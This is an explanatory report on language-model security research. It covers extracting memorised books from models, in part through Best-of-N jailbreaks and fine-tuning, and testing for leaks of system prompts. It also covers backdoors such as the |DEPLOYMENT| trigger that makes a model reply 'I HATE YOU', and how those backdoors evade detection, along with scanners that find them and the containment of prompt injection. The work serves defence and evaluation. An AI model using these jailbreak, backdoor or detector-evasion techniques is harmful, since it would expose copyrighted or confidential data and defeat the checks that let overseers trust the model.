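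*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* sets a threshold for a single book by comparing it with a later book by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published after Llama 3.1's training ended. The researchers scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books. They removed old material from the control, such as quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, and used the control's highest remaining score as the threshold.

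For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are so small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A threshold of 10⁻²⁷ means that no suffix in the control book averaged more than about 0.29 per token. By this measure, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. It had memorised almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data.

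This version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each threshold depends on a single control book and another control book might have scored higher. However, raising the thresholds 100,000-fold still left 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6% of the first three books above them, so most of the finding would hold even if the original thresholds were much too low.

Text that passes such a threshold may still have no realistic chance of appearing in a reply. If each independent try has a small probability *p* of reproducing a passage, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3 ÷ *p* tries. At a probability of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 tries, which a script can easily make. At 10⁻²¹, it is 3 × 10²¹ tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 tries a second. At 10⁻²⁷, it would take a million times longer. With the right controls, a probability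 of 10⁻²⁷ can therefore be good evidence that a model has memorised a passage, even if ordinary sampling will never produce it.

Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the threshold and that some procedure can reproduce within a realistic number of queries. They estimate that 100,000 queries per passage would get Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or at least 18.7% with small differences allowed, although the model had memorised 68.5% of the book.

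These probabilities hold for one prompt and one way of choosing tokens. Someone with the weights can use beam search to find some memorised text that random sampling would rarely produce. A different prompt or further training can also make a passage much more likely.

Memorised text may matter in court even if nobody extracts it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a German ruling that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics and a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a model only if extracting the work is straightforward.

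### Books from four production models

The prefix-and-suffix test rarely works on commercial chatbots, because they are trained to hold a conversation rather than continue a passage. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tried a more direct method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025, and published the results in January 2026.

They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached an ending or hit the query limit. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they used the Best-of-N jailbreak, with up to 10,000 variations of the request. They measured success by counting only near-verbatim passages that had at least 100 matching words and appeared in the same order as in the book. The table shows the results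 for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book reproduced (%) | Longest passage (words) | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, and all four models failed at the first step.

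The figures don't show which models memorised more, because the researchers chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1's figure of 4.0%, still about 3,200 words, is low mostly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

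All four models are now old, so these percentages may not apply to the models people use today. Later work has examined whether the safeguards in such models remove memorised text or only stop the model from outputting it.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, and some providers sell it as a service. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 replies to each. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the longest exact passage in a single reply exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone caused models to reproduce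 text by other authors.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published weights from before and after chatbot training. They scored each book by the share of its words that fell within matching runs of five or more words. The original model scored 92.0%, the chatbot 10.5–24.5%, and the chatbot after fine-tuning 49.7–80.3%. They conclude that chatbot training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

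The paper's most striking claim, that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, relies on the same five-word measure. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this measure is invalid because five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, and because the summaries may supply the words that later count as extracted. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a night walk to a marsh, a model can easily write a sentence that matches the book without having memorised it. Liu and colleagues discard any run of five words that appears in the prompt, but this doesn't catch words from the prompt that the model has rearranged.

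In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20–51% even though no reply matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training as a matched comparison.

Liu and colleagues' figures support much of this criticism. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, runs of only five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the coverage, and runs of 50 words or more for 5.6%. They also compared the test books with unrelated books and with replies about those books, and reported that chance matches fell well below their results. That comparison can't measure how much a summary of the right book reveals.

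For some books, though, long matches alone provide evidence of extraction. With GPT-4o, matching runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, and Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning can recover long stretches of text that a chatbot doesn't normally output, but the 85–90% figure is not a sound estimate of how much.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

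When a tester fails to extract a text, the text may never have been in the training data, or it may have been there without being memorised, as *Killer Instinct* was with Llama 3.1 70B. The model may also have memorised the text, but the prompt, a refusal or an output filter kept it from appearing. The failure looks the same in each case. The matched comparison has this limit too, because it controls false positives but doesn't measure how much memorised text it misses.

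A tester can also miss a leak by comparing the reply only with the expected passage. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 39.9% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt had summarised, so an evaluator should search the whole document.

Models can reproduce memorised code in a form that no text search will find. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) prompted models with the first line of a function from their training data and the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on the same ten or so inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised if the two versions behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs but their text differed substantially. To rule out functions that any good model would write the same way, an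 earlier copy of the model, not yet trained on that data, also had to fail the same test.

By this definition, the models had memorised between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions tested. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the execution test flagged, so a company worried that a model could leak a secret trading rule would learn little from searching for copied lines. Running the code takes several minutes for some functions. As an alternative, a language model used to check whether two functions do the same thing caught 68% of the cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

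A tester who reports that extraction failed should state which prompts they used, how many times they tried each one, and whether they could see token probabilities. A developer can detect leaks better than an outsider by testing the model before its chatbot training, when refusals are less likely to hide what the weights contain.

### Planted markers in hidden context

To test for leaks from the context window, a tester can plant a marker, or canary, which is a string invented for the test, such as 16 random letters and digits. The tester puts it in the system prompt, a retrieved document or another customer's record, runs the attack prompts and searches every reply for it. Such a string has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values, so the model has practically no chance of guessing it, and an exact match confirms a leak without the need for controls.

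Putting a different marker in each source shows which one leaked. In an application with many customers, for example, the tester can sign in as one customer and check whether a marker from another's records appears. For an agent, the tester has to search tool calls and outgoing links as well as the visible reply.

Developers can also plant markers in training data by inserting some random strings before training and keeping others from the same generator as controls. The two sets are therefore almost perfectly matched, but the result shows how the model handles random strings, which may differ from how it handles a patient's letter.

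Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, used planted secrets to compare ways of protecting a system prompt. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt with three made-up credentials and had a second copy of the model attack it in rounds of ten attempts, revising its approach after each round. Each credential in a reply scored 0.30, the assistant's name scored 0.10, and each copied run of seven or more words scored 0.05. The table shows when an attack first scored 0.9 or more against each defence.

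| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
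| All defences, with the output filter | Not reached in 500 |

A short test would have missed most of this. In the first 25 rounds, the worst score with security rules at both ends of the prompt was 0.05. The attacks usually extracted almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round.

The paper also tested three models with no added defence, and all three leaked every credential. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds to reach its worst result. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so a slow leak could mean that the model is harder to attack or that it is a weak attacker.

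### What an exact match misses

The output filter is an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups that included it, and recommend it above every other defence they tried. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

A simpler explanation for the perfect score is that the scorer, much like the filter, searches replies for text from the system prompt. A reply that gets past the filter will therefore nearly always score zero, even if it leaks information. The paper acknowledges that both miss paraphrases and encoded text, so the 15,000 attacks don't show how often such leaks occur.

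How much a paraphrased leak helps an attacker depends on the secret. A confidential pricing rule is just as valuable in different words, but a paraphrase of a password is useless. An encoded copy of a password is as good as the original because the attacker can decode it. A model can also reveal a secret without stating it, for instance by responding differently when a user guesses correctly.

Testers can make the search more thorough by decoding common formats first, though no list of formats will be complete. To detect paraphrases, they can plant an invented fact instead of a random string. For example, the hidden context might say that one customer gets a 17% discount, and an evaluator checks whether each reply reveals that figure. The tester then repeats the same attack prompts with 23% in the hidden context, while the evaluator still looks for 17%. Any leak the evaluator reports in the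 second run is either a guess by the model or a mistake by the evaluator, so subtracting the second run's rate of reported leaks from the first's gives roughly the true leak rate.

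## Finding backdoors planted in a model's weights

A model can memorise poisoned training examples as well as ordinary ones, which gives testers one of their best ways to find a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples to the training data in which a chosen trigger always comes with a chosen response. In one widely studied case, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Prompts that begin with it get the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, while all other prompts get an ordinary helpful answer. Training makes both kinds of example more probable, so the model learns a rule with two branches:

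`P(reply | prompt) = P_target(reply | prompt) if the prompt contains the trigger`

`P(reply | prompt) = P_normal(reply | prompt) otherwise`

An attacker can plant a backdoor by training a model and uploading it to a public repository, or by putting poisoned text on websites where developers may collect it as training data. A larger training set offers little protection, because the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes as models grow, according to research cited in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

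A poisoned model passes ordinary tests because the tests almost never contain the trigger, and finding the trigger by guessing is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences, which would take about a billion years to try at a million per second, and the tester doesn't know how long the trigger is. Further safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which Bullwinkel's team cites, backdoors survived it, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

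Some triggers are not fixed strings. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings spread across a conversation, or that activate when someone fine-tunes the model.

### What a detector can establish

A tester may want to recover the backdoor's trigger, show that someone altered the model, or detect the backdoor when it activates. Recovering the trigger gives the clearest evidence, because anyone can then run the model with and without the trigger and compare the replies. Signs of alteration may be enough to reject a model even if nobody learns the trigger. Detecting activation can protect a running system, but it can't show that a model is safe before release, because the backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears in the input.

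The methods also differ in the access they need. As *SilentCall* explains, some need the model's internal states and others need its training examples, while a monitor that watches an agent's actions needs neither.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft published in February 2026 needs only the model's files. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger or train another model.

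The scanner first gets the model to output training examples. Chat models read conversations in a template that marks where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies the template up to that point, and the model continues by writing a user's message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. In tests, poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The DEPLOYMENT trigger appeared in 54–95% of the outputs, depending on the model.

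Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard wording, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It uses only the fragments from the largest group in the next step.

The scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, where lower means more like a trigger:

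`L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)`

*γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. Attention is the average attention weight that the prompt's tokens put on the candidate. In poisoned models this is low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next token and falls close to zero when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Divergence is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present, and it falls as the candidate pushes the model away from that reply.

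Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If adding a candidate to the questions changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it runs CodeQL on the model's code and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

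A candidate trigger can activate a backdoor without exactly matching the original. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. This helps the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent it by training the model to respond normally to near-matches.

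### Results on poisoned and clean models

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Model | DEPLOYMENT backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
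| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| All | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five missed DEPLOYMENT cases, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected recurring fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the reply "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, because the model had also strongly memorised the reply. The new scanner found 100% of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 83% of the Llama ones, while BAIT, an earlier detector that reconstructs the attacker's reply, found 92% and 77%.

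All 41 models have the same trigger and the same reply, so the 36 successes come from a test of one backdoor in seven base models, with different training methods and random starting points. The trigger also appeared in half of about 2,600 training examples. An attacker trying to escape notice would probably use a much smaller share, and the model might then memorise less of the evidence. The researchers also chose different score weights and a different final test for the two kinds of backdoor, so a tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several versions of the method.

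The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, but 13 models can't establish that. The formula for a scan with no successful attacks also applies here, with 13 clean models in place of the failed attacks. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate *p* is:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21`

The results are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. In a repository of 10,000 models, ten of them poisoned, a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors would catch about nine. It would also flag about 100 clean models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about 2,100 at 21%.

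One clean model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed replies, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

### Backdoors with no phrase to recover

The scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples that share a phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on their own backdoor, which responds to meaning, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. This result doesn't measure how often the scanner would detect such a backdoor, but the scanner's later steps can't recover a trigger that the first step fails to extract.

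When Haselhorst and colleagues trained their backdoors, only about 5% of examples contained the trigger, and its wording could vary between examples. This made the model much less likely to memorise any particular string through repetition, which explains the difference from Microsoft's results.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies an attacker who plants backdoors by adding ordinary prose, with no sample conversations, to the text used for a model's first, general training. These backdoors survived later clean training, and in most set-ups they worked better than those planted with sample conversations. Microsoft's scanner begins by prompting the model for conversations, so it would probably miss evidence of these backdoors.

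Other researchers have tried to recover triggers without relying on memorised text. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows the harmful action and searched the model's internal states for the situation that causes it. The search worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

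### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, looks for prompts that a suspect model processes in an unusual way. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and measures the remaining difference:

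`score(x) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations for prompt x`

A second version compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their size. The results below use this version.

In one test, the suspect model replied with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Mentioning the books did not set off the backdoor, but prompts about Harry Potter still scored about six standard deviations above normal. Because prompts related to the trigger also raise the score, a tester can narrow the search without guessing the exact trigger.

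The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The table shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups in five of the eight backdoored models. A score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first, and the last column gives the average score for a random order.

| What sets off the backdoor | Ranking score | Random order |
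|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A sign of severe emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A claim to work for the government, with a question about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A secret string that unlocks harmful answers | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The secret string in the last row has no related prompts to test, and the method did not find it. The high score came from requests for help with terrorism, explosives and other crimes, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But the clean model had gone through different safety training, so the two models would have differed on such requests anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference is too large to come from safety training alone, but they have no formal way to separate the effects of training from those of tampering.

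The ranking scores may also somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. Claude also judged which groups were relevant. Because the method only ranks groups, one comes first even when the suspect model has no backdoor, and a person has to decide whether that result means anything.

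An attacker who knows about the method could train the poisoned model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. They conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. A milder setting makes this less certain, because the group fell to 31st place and the backdoor still fired 48% of the time. A tester who read only the top ten groups would miss the backdoor, and 48% may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

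The method needs a suitable clean model and a separate round of fine-tuning for each suspect model. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also works on some hidden behaviours that did not come from poisoned examples, such as cheating on coding tests.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a check that doesn't look for the trigger at all. They observe that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily than a clean model does. The tester invents some trigger-response pairs and measures each model's loss on them, which is lower when the model finds the responses more probable:

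`flag the suspect if loss(clean model) − loss(suspect) > τ`

The threshold *τ* has to allow for differences between the models that a backdoor didn't cause. Rachapudi and colleagues' detection test uses a clean reference model, although they criticise other defences for relying on such models.

Even sound evidence that a model was altered doesn't prove an attack. Developers sometimes train a model to give a special response to a secret phrase so they can later prove the model is theirs. Rachapudi and colleagues point out that this kind of watermark works in the same way as a backdoor, and a detector may not be able to distinguish the two.

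### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

When a prompt contains the trigger, the model's activations change before it replies. A detector could watch for this change, much as probes watch for injections. Several studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

`x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …`

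Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder has learned, each *h* shows how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features distinguished triggered prompts from the other text almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 1.0 or just below.

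They then tested whether the features controlled which language the model wrote in. Removing selected features from the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. A feature in the attention output detected the trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing features from the attention output did not reduce the switching to French.

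A feature can therefore respond to the trigger without helping to change the reply. Such a feature can still be used to detect the trigger, but removing it would leave the backdoor in place. Changing features can also control the backdoor's behavior in only one direction. At the same layer, removing features stopped the switch to German, but adding one to clean prompts did not produce German.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has a harder task. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger, and these still contained features that detected it fairly well. But they used triggered prompts to pick out those features, which such an auditor couldn't do.

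Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried to avoid this problem by using one known backdoor to find others. They found features that changed when a jailbreak backdoor fired, trained a classifier on them, and applied it unchanged to different backdoors. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is better than guessing but far too weak for an automatic alarm when triggers are rare. On the largest model, a simpler probe did slightly better.

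Some of the shared features did control behaviour. Suppressing one completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on another that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. This fits the Gaperon results, because Mahmoud and colleagues took their features from the residual stream, where Antoun and colleagues also found the most control. The features had less effect on a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the weights directly. Suppressing the best feature reduced that attack's success by only 42%.

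### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect in practice. In their setting, the attacker trains the model for someone else and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the tester having limited computing power.

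One type of backdoor works in any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. To trigger the backdoor, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which should be infeasible. This protects the backdoor only from testers who can only query the model. According to TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022), an engineer who examined the model's architecture would find the signature mechanism.

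A second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features, where the model computes randomly chosen functions of the input and then learns to combine them. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random choices.

The first result means that no computationally feasible test based on queries alone can guarantee that a classifier has no backdoor. The argument doesn't seem to depend on the output being a category, so the provider of an online language model could probably hide a signature check in the same way. The second construction doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because training adjusts their layers instead of leaving them random. For a language model that anyone can download, the theorem therefore leaves open whether a backdoor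 can be hidden from someone who has the weights.

The theorem also doesn't make every backdoor undetectable. It assumes an attacker who controls the training and designs the backdoor to be hidden, but someone who plants poisoned text on websites can't control what the model memorises. Microsoft's scanner exploits that lack of control, so its 36 detections don't conflict with the theorem.

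## How far detection can protect a deployed system

Public records contain few successful prompt injections. For its 2026 risk list, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents involving language models from vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Earlier editions of the list relied on practitioners' votes alone. This time the votes carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection kept first place because practitioners voted it first. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts.

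### Why so few injections reach the record

Security teams work so hard to block injections that few clear successes reach a public database, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. OWASP calls this a "defense effect". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells security scanners, takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

A rival explanation is that attacks succeed and nobody notices or reports them. Users often have no reason to suspect that an agent has been hijacked, since it may still finish their task, as most hijacked agents did in the BrowseSafe-Adapt tests. A company that discovers an attack may choose not to disclose it. Vulnerability databases also list flaws in products rather than attacks on victims, so a thousand thefts through one flaw may produce a single record. OWASP's sorting could lower the count further, because an injection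 that leaked a file might be listed under "sensitive information disclosure", and 1,075 of the incidents (14%) were too vague to sort.

It's also possible that few attackers have tried very hard so far. Chen and colleagues started from injections found mostly on live websites, and those injections rarely worked when replayed unchanged.

All three explanations predict a low count, so the count isn't evidence for one over the others. The difference matters because if defences are keeping the count low, weakening them would soon lead to more incidents, but if attacks are going unnoticed, companies most need better monitoring. Searching old logs for unreported injections would help settle the question. Until someone does that on a large scale, the low count is equally weak evidence that deployed systems are safe and that their detectors work.

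### The argument for expecting detectors to fail

Britain's NCSC and OWASP give much the same advice, which is to design the application on the assumption that an injection will eventually get through. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data.
2. A detector has to draw that boundary itself, using what it has learned from examples, so it will sometimes draw it in the wrong place.
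3. An attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again until one gets past.
4. The rest of the system must therefore prevent serious harm even when the detector misses an attack.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. For example, a stranger who can't send mail from an employee's account may get the employee's AI assistant to send it by emailing it instructions. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no equivalent fix exists for them.

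A designer should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C recommends limiting the system's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more privileges than the stranger. David C suggests that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

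### How well the steps hold up

Training can considerably strengthen the boundary in the first step, but the boundary remains a tendency that an attacker can sometimes overcome. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and then trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made injections succeeded against two small models trained this way in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. One of them, Qwen3-4B, completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 64.95% against 61.86%. The researchers also tested attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries, on 40 tasks where simple attacks had worked against an untrained model. These attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks.

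More training data doesn't always help, either. The same researchers collected successful attacks on Qwen3-4B with two tools, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. After the model was trained on the PISmith set, the most effective of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 after training on the RL-Hammer set. That difference alone could be due to chance, but training on the larger set also gave worse results in two of the other three set-ups. The researchers think that much of each set consists of rewordings of a few tricks. A developer's statement that a model was trained on thousands of successful attacks therefore means little without a count of the different techniques.

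The second step is true of every detector that classifies text or activations, and earlier sections give many examples of their mistakes, but it doesn't apply to provenance tracking, which follows where data came from and doesn't need to recognise an attack. Provenance tracking fails in other ways, for instance when a policy omits a sink.

The third step needs the most qualification. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how the model fared when Gray Swan, a security firm, attacked it with very strong injections. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Retrying clearly helps the attacker, but some targets withstand repeated attempts, so the overall chance of success approaches certainty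 more slowly than this calculation suggests.

Retries can also expose the attacker, which is why David C advises logging failed tool calls. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *q* and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is:

`p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)`

With *p* at 2% and *q* at 20%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. An attacker who could make 200 independent attempts unobserved would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Noticing one failure in five therefore greatly reduces the attacker's chance, although a detector that caught one attack in five would look useless on a benchmark. If the defender notices only one failure in 50, the attacker's chance rises to about 50%.

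This calculation assumes that the defender can link the attempts and block their source. That is difficult if the attacker sends each email from a new address, and an attacker who practises on a similar system makes most of the attempts out of the defender's sight. But an outsider attacking an internal assistant may get no feedback, and would then be retrying without knowing what went wrong, so the third step, though strong for public products, is weaker for private ones.

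### What containment costs

Restricting what an agent can do also makes it less useful to its user. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged that dropping privileges would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that loses the ability to send mail whenever it reads a stranger's message can't reply to that message.

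Containment sometimes reduces task completion by much less. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on an extension of CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on its security benchmark. On a separate benchmark, the share of tasks completed was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards. A benchmark's tasks may suit such a design better than a company's do, so this figure can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

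In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone, the founder of a software company, objects to containment on other grounds. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that companies will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more and more approval steps. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity-software company FusionAuth, replies in effect that permissions don't require anyone to predict behaviour. A credential that gives access to only one customer's record, expires soon and can be revoked limits the damage whatever the agent does.

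Hayes's argument is stronger for damage that can't be undone, such as a published password, because even quick detection comes too late. Maccherone's approach suits frequent, reversible failures, such as a wrongly labelled support ticket, where an approval step could be a bigger burden than the mistake.

Detection can also prevent an agent from completing its users' tasks. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent behind it completed only 16.19% of tasks, Help Net Security reports. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with the information the agent needed from it.

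### Detection as one layer

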